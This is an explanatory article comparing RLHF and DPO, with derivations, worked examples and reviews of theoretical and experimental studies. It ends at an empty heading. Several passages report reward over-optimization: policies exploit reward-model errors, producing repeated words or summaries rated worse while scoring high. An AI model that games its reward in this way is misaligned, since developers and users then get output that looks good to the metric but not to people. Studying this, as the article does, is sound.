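# Steering language models with human preferences, with and without a reward model

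## Training a language model on human preferences, with and without a reward model

Preference training uses people's choices between answers to change how a language model behaves. Each *preference pair* consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which a person has marked as better. Developers collect thousands of these pairs and use them in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict people's choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model directly on the pairs. Both methods give raters some control over the model. Researchers have used proofs, experiments and studies of raters to examine how much control raters have, and whether using a reward model weakens that control, strengthens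 it or moves it elsewhere.

RLHF is the older method. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied it to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, training GPT-2 to continue stories in a happier or more descriptive style. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it for summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. It reached paying customers with InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) at Stanford introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO replaces the reward model and the reinforcement learning with a single classification loss.

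### The starting model and the pairs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a *policy* and write it as $\pi(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the answer. All the training described here moves probability from some answers to others.

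Developers start with a model pretrained on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, training it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. In the first round, which is usually supervised, people write good answers and the model learns to predict them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this round. Developers then freeze a copy of the resulting model, called the *reference model*, and keep later training from moving the model too far from it.

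Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate text. Stiennon and colleagues point out that this doesn't penalize important errors more than minor ones, so making up a fact counts the same as picking the wrong synonym. Comparisons are meant to fix this, because a person who compares two answers can tell these errors apart. Comparisons also turned out to be easier to work with than ratings. When Ziegler and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 10, they found that two good raters would use the scale differently, and that scores drifted during training as raters got used to the changing model.

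To learn from comparisons, both methods need a link between "how good is this answer" and "which answer will a person pick". The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

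$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing. The model also puts all answers to a prompt on one scale, so two raters who disagree because they want different things look the same as one rater who is sometimes careless. Using a single scale is a strong assumption, since the raters for InstructGPT agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time.

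### RLHF step by step

The developer first collects pairs of answers ranked by preference. For each prompt, the reference model (and later sometimes a partly trained policy) writes several answers, and a rater ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers at once for each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

Next comes the reward model. It starts as a copy of the language model, with the last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. For a pair with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, training reduces the loss

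$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the part inside the logarithm is the probability that the reward model gives to the rater's choice. The loss is small when that probability is high. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models matched 72.4 percent of the choices of raters whose choices they were trained on, which is about how often the raters agreed with each other. They matched 69.6 percent of the choices of other raters.

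From here on the rater is out of the loop. The policy, which starts as a copy of the reference model, writes answers to a fresh set of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT went through this stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. The goal of the stage is to find the policy that maximizes

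$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

In words, this is the average reward of the answers the policy writes, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The distance in the penalty is the *KL divergence*. To compute it, take answers that the policy writes, ask how many times likelier each one is under the policy than under the reference model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. It is zero when the two models agree. For happy story continuations, Ziegler and colleagues tuned the penalty to hold the divergence at 10, so a typical continuation was around 22,000 times as likely under the trained policy as under the original model. (The continuations ran to about two dozen tokens, so the change per token was far less dramatic.)

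The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. A high value keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a low one allows larger changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the original reason for the penalty, which is that a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in a test that rewarded positive sentiment, the policy answered a romantic passage with strings of repeated words. Stiennon and colleagues varied $\beta$ and found that a little optimization made summaries better according to raters, while a lot made them worse even though the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

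In the story experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to pick the happiest or most descriptive continuation, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Part of the goal therefore came from the reference model and the developers' choice of $\beta$.

Developers can repeat the cycle, collecting new pairs from the improved policy and refitting the reward model. Even if they don't, RLHF with PPO is *online* training because the policy learns from answers it has just generated, whereas *offline* training uses a fixed set of answers.

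### DPO step by step

DPO keeps the pairs, the reference model and the Bradley-Terry model. It drops the separate reward model and, in its original form, the sampling of new answers. The developer runs both answers of each pair through the policy and through the reference model, notes the four probabilities, and adjusts the policy to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

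The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the score $r(x,y)$ replaced by an *implicit reward*, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability when training began. The implicit reward is positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. The loss falls when the preferred answer's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected answer's. Rafailov and colleagues derive this loss from the RLHF objective and report that DPO controls the sentiment of generated text better than PPO does.

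Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected answer, giving more weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently puts in the wrong order. A simpler method that changed the probabilities without this weighting produced summaries consisting of the word "when" repeated.

According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DPO fits a reward to the pairs just as RLHF does, but stores it in the policy. Lambert calls the idea that DPO has no reward model a common misunderstanding. DPO also keeps the setting $\beta$ from RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries.

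### One pair through both procedures

Stiennon and colleagues print a Reddit post that makes a convenient example. A 20-year-old man has his first ever date the next day. He and the girl, whom he met at a festival, will cycle to the beach, and he wants tips. Summary A, from a model with supervised training only, says that he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and do. Summary B, from a model trained with human feedback, mentions the first date, the cycling and the nerves. Suppose that a rater prefers B. (The numbers below are arithmetic on the two formulas, chosen for illustration.)

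RLHF uses the rater's choice to train the reward model. If A and B start with equal scores, the reward model gives the rater's choice a probability of 50 percent. Training on this pair and many others might put B ahead by 1.1 points, which corresponds to 75 percent. This step changes the weights of the reward model, which will later score summaries of other posts, but does not yet change the language model. The rater cannot control what the reward model learns from her choice. She may have liked the detail about cycling, but B is also three words longer than A, and a reward model could learn to favour length. Stiennon and colleagues found something similar when they tested their reward model with 6.7 billion parameters on pairs in which an editor had improved a summary by shortening it. The model scored the better version higher 62.6 percent of the time, while people preferred it 76.4 percent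 of the time.

The policy starts learning only then, from summaries that the rater has never seen. In the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the reward model learned from at most 60,000 human judgments and then scored two million answers, more than thirty for each human judgment.

In DPO, the rater's choice trains the language model directly. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the probability of the rater's choice is again 50 percent. To raise it to 75 percent with $\beta$ at 0.1, training has to increase the probability of B relative to A by a factor of about 59,000. If that change is spread evenly over two summaries of thirty tokens each, each token of B becomes about 20 percent more likely and each token of A about 17 percent less likely. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a factor of 9 is enough. How far the same choice moves the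 model therefore depends on the $\beta$ the developer sets.

DPO can still produce behavior that the raters did not choose. The loss depends only on the margin between the two answers, and Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both, the rejected one more steeply. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared. The policy will also generalize from the pair to other posts, and it may learn to favor length or detail, much as a reward model might. But in RLHF a developer can examine the reward model before using it to train the policy, as Stiennon and colleagues did with their shortened summaries, whereas in DPO the reward forms only as the policy changes.

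### Four meanings of control

Controlling a model through people's preferences can mean several things, and a method may do well on one of them and badly on another.

*Reach* is whether the model moves to the goal. Ziegler and colleagues got good reach on style. Raters preferred continuations from the model trained for descriptiveness over the original model's 86 percent of the time. Reach has to be measured against what people wanted, because a rising reward doesn't prove it, as the over-optimized summaries showed.

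*Precision* is whether training changes anything besides the intended behavior. When Ziegler and colleagues moved from stories to summaries, their models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles. They had instructed raters to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. InstructGPT got better at following instructions but worse at several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". Raising $\beta$ did not fully remove it, and mixing some of the original pretraining into the updates worked better.

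*Adjustability* is whether the goal can change after the labels have been collected. InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the training pairs still reflected the earlier priority. Some adjustments need no new labels. A developer can retrain with another $\beta$, and in RLHF can also add a rule to the score. Ziegler and colleagues did this by giving a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in roughly the right place. Plain DPO has no separate score to add such a rule to.

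*Influence* is how much data it takes to change the model's behavior. Changing its style took little data, with 5,000 comparisons working about as well as 20,000. For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues used up to 60,000 comparisons, and Stiennon and colleagues released a set of 64,832. Needing less data makes it easier for a small group to steer a model, whether or not its goal is legitimate.

### Who supplies the preferences

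A *preference supplier* is anyone whose choices become training data, such as a paid rater, a user whose feedback the developer trains on, or a developer who writes preference pairs. Their positions are very unequal, as InstructGPT shows.

About 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, rated the answers by choosing between them. OpenAI's researchers selected the contractors, partly for how often they agreed with the researchers on a trial task. The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. One instruction told raters to reward humility about what one can know, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much on simple questions. If so, the instruction affected the model's behavior through the raters' choices and the reward model trained on them. Customers' prompts determined which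 situations the model trained on, but customers did not rate the answers.

Developers can also undo the raters' work, even by accident. In one run by Ziegler and colleagues, a coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. Because the error rewarded the model for text the raters disliked, it learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English. This happened while the researchers were asleep. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that letting any rater halt training would have prevented it.

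More recently, many developers have stopped asking people to make each choice. According to Lambert, most popular datasets for DPO and similar methods now consist of judgments by a strong language model. Two open models, SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3, were trained on pairs in which the preferred answer came from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected one from a very small model of the same family. The developers treated the large model's answer as the better one in every pair, without comparing the answers individually.

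## What the mathematics says about removing the reward model

An early argument for DPO was that it gives people finer control over a language model than RLHF does. In RLHF, the policy learns only from the reward model's scores. If the reward model *underfits*, meaning that it captures only part of the pattern in the raters' choices, the rest never reaches the policy. DPO avoids this because it trains no separate reward model. Skeptics replied that underfitting may be a problem of small models. Rafailov and colleagues ran their experiments on models of at most six billion parameters, and a larger reward model may fit the raters' choices well. Defenders of DPO answered that reward models kept improving as they grew, so even the largest probably still underfit.

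Underfitting is not always harmful, and removing the reward model does not always eliminate it, contrary to the assumptions in the exchange. The reasons are easiest to see in the derivation of DPO.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

For one prompt and a fixed reward $r$, the RLHF objective with the KL divergence written out is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

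To find the policy that maximizes it, take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and divide by whatever number $Z$ makes the results add up to one. This gives a new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

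Substituting this expression for $r$ in the objective cancels the reference model and leaves $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the KL term depends on the policy, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the policy equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective for this reward, and PPO is a way of approaching it by trial and error.

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by reading the equation for $r$ in the other direction. Any policy is the best policy for some reward, and the equation gives that reward in terms of the policy. It still contains $Z$, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z$, so it drops out:

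$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$.

In principle, an implicit reward can replace a separate reward model without loss. Two rewards that differ by an amount depending only on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, apart from such a shift, every reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model can be written as an implicit reward. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO have the same solutions, for any number of preference pairs, if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, the policy network can represent the best policy,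 and both methods optimize perfectly. Under those conditions, removing the reward model doesn't change how much control raters have.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference model answers a certain prompt formally 20 percent of the time and informally 80 percent, and that 90 percent of raters prefer the formal answer. A 90 percent preference means odds of 9:1, so the gap between the two rewards is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies the odds of a formal answer by $e^{2.2/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 1, the odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, and the policy answers formally 69 percent of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the odds rise to 81:4, and the policy answers formally 95 percent of the time.

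DPO gives the same figures. Its loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. With $\beta$ at 1, raising the formal share from 20 to 69 percent produces this difference, because the formal answer then has an implicit reward of 1.24 and the informal one −0.96. Neither method reproduces the 90 percent that the raters voted for, because the votes determine only the reward gap, and the formal share after training also depends on the reference model and $\beta$.

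Now suppose that the reward model underfits and gives a gap of 1. With $\beta$ at 1, the formal share reaches only 40 percent, so the language model still answers informally most of the time even though raters favored formal answers nine to one. The usual accuracy check would not detect the problem, because the reward model still scores the formal answer higher and so matches 90 percent of the raters' choices, as a perfect one would. Comparing its predicted probabilities with those choices would reveal the error, because a gap of 1 implies that only 73 percent of raters prefer the formal answer.

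| $\beta$ | 90% prefer formal, gap fitted correctly | 90% prefer formal, reward model reports a gap of 1 | All prefer formal, gap fitted without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 29% | 100% |
| 1 | 69% | 40% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 65% | 100% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |

*Share of formal answers after training, from a starting share of 20 percent.*

A developer can correct this error by lowering $\beta$ to about 0.46, which brings the share back to 69 percent. This works because there is only one prompt. If the reward model understates the gap by different amounts on different prompts, no single value of $\beta$ corrects them all. The size of the gap also matters less when $\beta$ is low. At DPO's default of 0.1, both reward models make the policy formal almost every time. Underfitting is more harmful when the reward model misses a distinction entirely.

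### When every label agrees

The last column of the table shows what happens when all the raters prefer the formal answer. The loss is about 0.007 for a gap of 5 and about 0.00005 for a gap of 10. A larger gap always fits better, so the fitted gap has no upper limit. Dividing an unlimited gap by $\beta$ leaves it unlimited, so raising $\beta$ doesn't change where training ends up. In a dataset with a single label for each pair, every pair is unanimous by definition, and the model can learn that raters sometimes disagree only through what it carries over from other prompts.

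In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) use this case to argue in favor of underfitting. The ideal reward model for unanimous labels would also give an infinite gap, but real reward models give a finite one, so $\beta$ keeps its effect. With a gap of 4, the policy in the example answers formally 93 percent of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 65 percent when $\beta$ is 2. DPO removes the reward model and, with it, this limit on the gap.

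Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), to restore a limit. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write the IPO loss as the squared distance between the implicit reward gap and 1. The gap is then 1 when raters are unanimous and 0.8 when 90 percent agree. Under unanimous raters, the formal share is 40 percent with $\beta$ at 1 and 65 percent with $\beta$ at 0.5, so IPO produces by design the same policy as the underfitted reward model in the table. The drawback is that strong majorities of different sizes produce similar policies. With $\beta$ at 1, going from 90 percent agreement to full agreement raises the formal share only from 36 to 40 percent.

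The argument is incomplete, because a developer can also stop training a policy early. Stopping DPO early leaves a finite gap and a policy that still gives some informal answers. But then the learning rate and the number of training steps determine how far the policy moves, and these are harder to reason about than $\beta$. Azar and colleagues are right that a reward model can limit how far the policy moves, but whether it does in a given project depends on how thoroughly the developer trains the reward model.

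### Answers outside the pairs

The two methods also differ in how they treat answers that nobody compared. In a variant of the example, the reference model gives 20 percent formal answers, 79 percent informal ones and 1 percent garbled ones, and no preference pair contains a garbled answer. The DPO loss depends only on the margin within each pair, so a policy that produces garbled text 90 percent of the time has exactly the same loss as the ideal policy if it splits the other 10 percent between formal and informal answers in the same ratio as that policy does.

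In RLHF, every garbled answer the policy writes during training gets a score and counts toward the KL penalty. If the reward model scores garbled answers the same as informal ones, the best policy with $\beta = 1$ produces them 0.4 percent of the time. If it mistakenly scores them high, RLHF will also go wrong, so the protection depends on how accurately the reward model scores text outside its training data.

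According to Raheja and Pochhi, Song and colleagues showed more generally that offline methods such as DPO are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the preference pairs cover the answers any policy might give, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the answers the best policy would give. For that guarantee to hold, a DPO dataset has to include examples of behavior that the person supplying the preferences would never think to ask about.

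### When one of the models cannot represent the goal

The equivalence between the two methods assumes that both the reward model and the policy can represent the right solution. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) study what happens when one or both models are misspecified, meaning they can't represent the right solution however much data they get. To isolate this effect, they assume unlimited preference pairs and perfect optimization. They score each policy by the true reward of its answers minus the usual KL penalty, the quantity both methods are meant to maximize.

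If both models are adequate, RLHF and DPO do equally well, as the derivation implies.

**A weak reward model and an adequate policy.** The underfitting argument holds in an example from Shi and colleagues with one prompt and three answers, each of which the reference model gives a third of the time. Raters like A and B equally and dislike C, but the reward model can only score C exactly halfway between A and B. This would happen if, for example, the reward model could measure only length, and A was short, B was long and C was halfway between. Scoring long answers higher would fit the choices of B over C better but the choices of A over C worse, so the best fit gives all three the same score. A policy trained on those scores still gives C a third of the time, whatever $\beta$ is. If A and B each beat C in 90 percent of comparisons and $\beta$ is 1, DPO with a flexible policy reduces C's share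 to about 5 percent.

**An adequate reward model and a weak policy.** In this case the policy has the blind spot, so the change in C's log probability always lies halfway between the changes for A and B. DPO fails for the same reason the reward model did, and leaves each answer with a probability of one third. RLHF does better because it has the true rewards and searches for the best available policy. That policy strongly favors either A or B, since this is the only way to make C rare. With a reward of 12 for A and B, a reward of zero for C, $\beta$ at 1 and a cap on how strongly the policy can favor A or B, the share of C falls to 12 percent.

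The RLHF policy in that version avoids the bad answer more often, but it gives one of the two good answers 87 percent of the time and the other less than 2 percent, although raters liked them equally. The scoring does not capture this side effect. In terms of the four meanings of control, RLHF gains reach and loses some precision.

Shi and colleagues also tried *online DPO*, which samples new pairs of answers from the policy as it trains and labels them using the true preferences. Even with a sampling scheme designed to bring online DPO close to the RLHF objective, the policy in this example still gives each answer a probability of one third, because it cannot represent the preferences that the new comparisons show.

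If the reward model and the policy are weak in the same ways, RLHF and ordinary DPO again give the same result, but online DPO can beat both. In another three-answer example, where raters prefer A to B and B to C, ordinary DPO gives the best answer about 59 percent of the time and online DPO gives it about 87 percent. The comparison isn't quite even, because online DPO keeps collecting new judgments from raters, while RLHF in this analysis trains its reward model only once.

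If the blind spots differ, either method can do better. A more capable reward model doesn't guarantee a better result for RLHF. In one construction, it ranks the answers correctly but reports gaps twice as large as the true ones, so the policy overshoots. Shi and colleagues conclude from all these cases that, in general, RLHF produces the best available policy for its learned reward, DPO does the same for its implicit reward, and the better policy comes from whichever of the two is closer to the true reward.

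### Which case is more likely

The four cases are symmetrical on paper, so DPO would seem to have as good a chance as RLHF. Shi and colleagues argue that in practice the policy is more likely to be the weak one. A reward model scores a finished answer. A policy writes one token at a time, and at each step it has to take into account what the rest of the answer is likely to be worth. For an unfinished answer $s$, that worth is

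$$q^*(s)=\beta\log\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}\left[e^{\,q^*(s,t)/\beta}\right]$$

where $t$ is the next token, and for a finished answer $q^*$ is just the reward. The expectation runs over the reference model's choices, so the policy has to learn a mixture of what raters want and what the reference model tends to do.

Suppose that raters care only about whether an answer ends with a source, that an answer with a source has a reward of $\ln 9$ and one without has a reward of zero, and that $\beta$ is 1. A reward model only needs to check the end of the answer, but a DPO-trained policy must also learn the value of each opening. If the reference model cites a source 20 percent of the time after one opening and 60 percent of the time after another, the openings have values of about 0.96 and 1.76. To match the best policy exactly, the DPO-trained policy must get these values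 right for every opening and every later token.

Shi and colleagues checked their cases on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, using a public dataset of prompts about safety. They treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward, so they knew the right answer. To represent an adequate reward model, they gave RLHF the true reward. To represent a weak one, they trained only the last block and output layer of a reward model. They made the policy weak by freezing the first half of its blocks.

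The results matched the theory's predictions. RLHF did better with the true reward and a weak policy, and DPO did better with a weak reward model and a full policy. When both were weak, RLHF did worse, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a reward model that was too limited. With both models adequate, RLHF gained a clear advantage when the researchers scaled the rewards up, because online DPO's loss then tracks the real objective less closely. All these experiments used online DPO, which few of the proofs cover. The models were also small, and the experiments used no human ratings. They show that the effects can occur in a real language model, but give little evidence of how large they would be in a large one.

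Shi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the original DPO experiments. For the sentiment task, Rafailov and colleagues used a reward model that started from GPT-2-large and trained for only three epochs. That makes it fairly weak, and with a weak reward model, DPO would be expected to beat PPO, as it did on that task. The original evidence for finer control may therefore come from the case that favors DPO most.

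### The cost in preference pairs

All of this assumes unlimited data. With a limited number of preference pairs, training may not find the right solution even if the model can represent it, and the more complicated target takes more pairs to learn.

Shi and colleagues prove this for a task in which an answer consists of two tokens. A list of $d$ features describes the first token, and raters care about only $k$ of them, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$. People choosing a phone, for example, may look at its price and one or two other things out of the dozens on the specification sheet. The error is the average squared difference between the fitted and the true reward gaps over the $n$ pairs in the dataset. A reward model that exploits the short list of relevant features has an error of order

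$$\frac{k\log d}{n}$$

DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, whatever estimation method is used. The preferences are sparse, but the value of a first token also depends on what the reference model is likely to write next. This involves all $d$ features, so DPO has to estimate every one.

The theorem assumes that both models are linear in their features and can represent the right solution, and that the part of the reward that concerns the second token is already known. Shi and colleagues prove the limit on DPO only for datasets with at least on the order of $d^2$ pairs. They don't extend the proof to answers of three or more tokens, though they expect the same effect there.

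The advantage also depends on fitting the reward model with an estimator that limits how many features can have nonzero weight. Finding the best such set of features is computationally hard in general. The practical substitute, which penalizes the total size of the weights, has a weaker guarantee, of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. With 1,000 features, 50 of which matter, and a million pairs, the first estimator's error is about 0.0003 and DPO's is about 0.001, ignoring constants. The practical estimator's error is only guaranteed to be at most about 0.019. In the range where the limit on DPO applies, that guarantee is never better than $d/n$. The proof therefore establishes an advantage for reward learning only with an estimator that developers don't normally use.

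The size of the advantage depends on how sparse preferences are. Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Yao and colleagues that an effective reward model could rely on 4.2 to 7.5 percent of its features. With 1,000 features, $k\log d$ comes to between 290 and 520, against 1,000 for DPO. By this arithmetic, the reward model would need between a third and a half as many pairs as DPO. That reduction is useful, but much smaller than the formulas suggest when $k$ is tiny.

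In a second set of experiments, Shi and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs and compared how well their rewards predicted preferences for two goals, labelled "better" and "safer" in the dataset. On both goals, the separate reward model did better than the DPO policy as the number of pairs fell. It used an ordinary output layer instead of the special estimator, so the advantage seems to hold more broadly than the theorem shows.

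Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had compared the methods earlier in a simpler setting, with linear rewards and policies that choose a whole answer at once. They measure how far each method's average true reward falls below the best possible. Let $d_R$ be the number of parameters in the reward model and $d_P$ the number in the policy. Apart from a term that both methods share, the shortfall is of order

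$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\ \text{ for RLHF}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n}\ \text{ for DPO}$$

If the developer sets $\beta$ to about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, the DPO term also becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and the two terms differ only in whether they depend on the size of the policy or the reward model. A policy with 100 times as many parameters as the reward model then needs roughly 100 times as many pairs for the same result. The guarantee for DPO also requires the policy's features to capture everything that the reward's features do, so the policy can't be simpler than the reward model.

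But the RLHF term in these formulas isn't always the smaller one. For a fixed $\beta$, the DPO term shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and the RLHF term only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With models of equal size and $\beta$ at 0.1, the DPO term becomes smaller after about 100 preference pairs per parameter, leaving out constants. Nika and colleagues also looked at true rewards that the reward model can't represent. RLHF then has an extra error that no amount of data removes, whereas DPO's extra error shrinks as the developer lowers $\beta$. This supports the underfitting argument, but lowering $\beta$ also makes the DPO term in the formula larger, so the developer needs more preference pairs to get the improvement.

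### Why a reward model can help without adding information

A reward model learns what raters want only from the preference pairs, so it can't contain more information about their preferences than the pairs do. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. It also applies to answers that the policy generates during training, because their scores come from the same reward model. Swamy and colleagues tried to explain why developers of the most capable models have mostly kept the two-stage procedure even so.

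The researchers first checked that the advantage of using a reward model was real. They trained models from the Pythia family to summarize Reddit posts, using the preference data that Stiennon and colleagues released. To make the comparison fair, they trained both policies with the DPO loss. The first policy trained directly on the human pairs. For the second, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same checkpoint. The policy then generated 25 summaries for each post, and the researchers used the ones the reward model ranked best and worst as a new pair for DPO. When GPT-4o compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries, the second policy's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. Its lead stayed about the same when the researchers shrank the dataset.

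This "online DPO" differs from the version that Shi and colleagues analyzed because the reward model provides the new labels and no rater sees the new summaries. The improvement therefore can't come from additional human judgment.

Swamy and colleagues then tested other explanations. A second pass over the human pairs didn't match the gain from a round with the reward model, so extra training steps don't explain that gain. Nearly tripling the number of posts barely changed the win rate, though more new summaries should have helped more if they worked only by making the optimization easier. The reward model also improved a DPO-trained policy when all the training pairs came from a single model, which counts against the idea that reward models only make better use of varied data.

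Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. In their example of a maze, recognizing a good route only requires knowing that it must reach the exit without passing through a wall, which a few examples can teach, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A network trained on limited data tends to find simple rules first, so the reward model has a good chance of finding the rule behind the raters' choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to follow that rule. In effect, RLHF searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO would get the same result if it were restricted to the same policies, but they know of no practical way to impose that restriction except by training a reward model.

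If their explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. They tested this first by asking for summaries of only two words, and the reward model improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary written by a person. To judge by that standard, a model has to know the reference summary, and a model that knows it can copy it. In this test, the reward model gave no improvement. In ordinary summarization, by contrast, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which fits the idea that judging is the simpler task.

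If making the reward model bigger doesn't help, as that last result suggests, then lack of capacity probably wasn't holding it back, at least for summaries. The skeptics in the original dispute seem to have been right about this task. In the same experiments, the separate reward model predicted held-out human choices better than the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy did.

The evidence is still indirect. Swamy and colleagues never measured how simple the raters' rule was, and the two-word test changed the source of the labels as well as the length of the answers. They claim only that this hypothesis has the least evidence against it. If it is right, the advantage should also vanish with enough data, because a large enough set of pairs would determine the right policy everywhere. They didn't have enough data to reach that point.

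A reward model's bias toward simple rules helps when the goal is simple, such as accurate and readable summaries, but could hurt when the goal has exceptions. Suppose a company wants formal answers in general, informal ones for returning customers, and formal ones again when there is a complaint. A reward model that learns "formal is better" will match most of the raters' choices, but the exceptions will be lost before the policy starts training. None of these experiments tested goals of that kind. The closest was the ROUGE-L experiment, where the reward model did about as well as DPO.

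### The form of the control claim that survives

Removing the reward model does not always give DPO finer control, because DPO's implicit reward can also underfit. Its target is usually more complicated than a separate reward model's and takes more preference pairs to learn.

The proofs of Shi and colleagues and of Nika and colleagues support a narrower claim that DPO can teach a policy a distinction the available reward model cannot represent, provided that the policy can represent it and there are enough pairs to establish it. This applies best to a developer with a small or hastily trained reward model, a capable policy, and a large set of pairs about a goal with many exceptions. A developer with few pairs and a simple goal will probably get closer to that goal by training a reward model first.

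Even the narrower claim is about how accurately a policy can follow the preference pairs, not how well people can control how far it goes. When the labels are unanimous, DPO can push a policy all the way to one kind of answer, and $\beta$ has no effect. This gives the people who supply the pairs more power over the model and the developer less control over when to stop.

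## Experiments that steer a model toward one chosen behaviour

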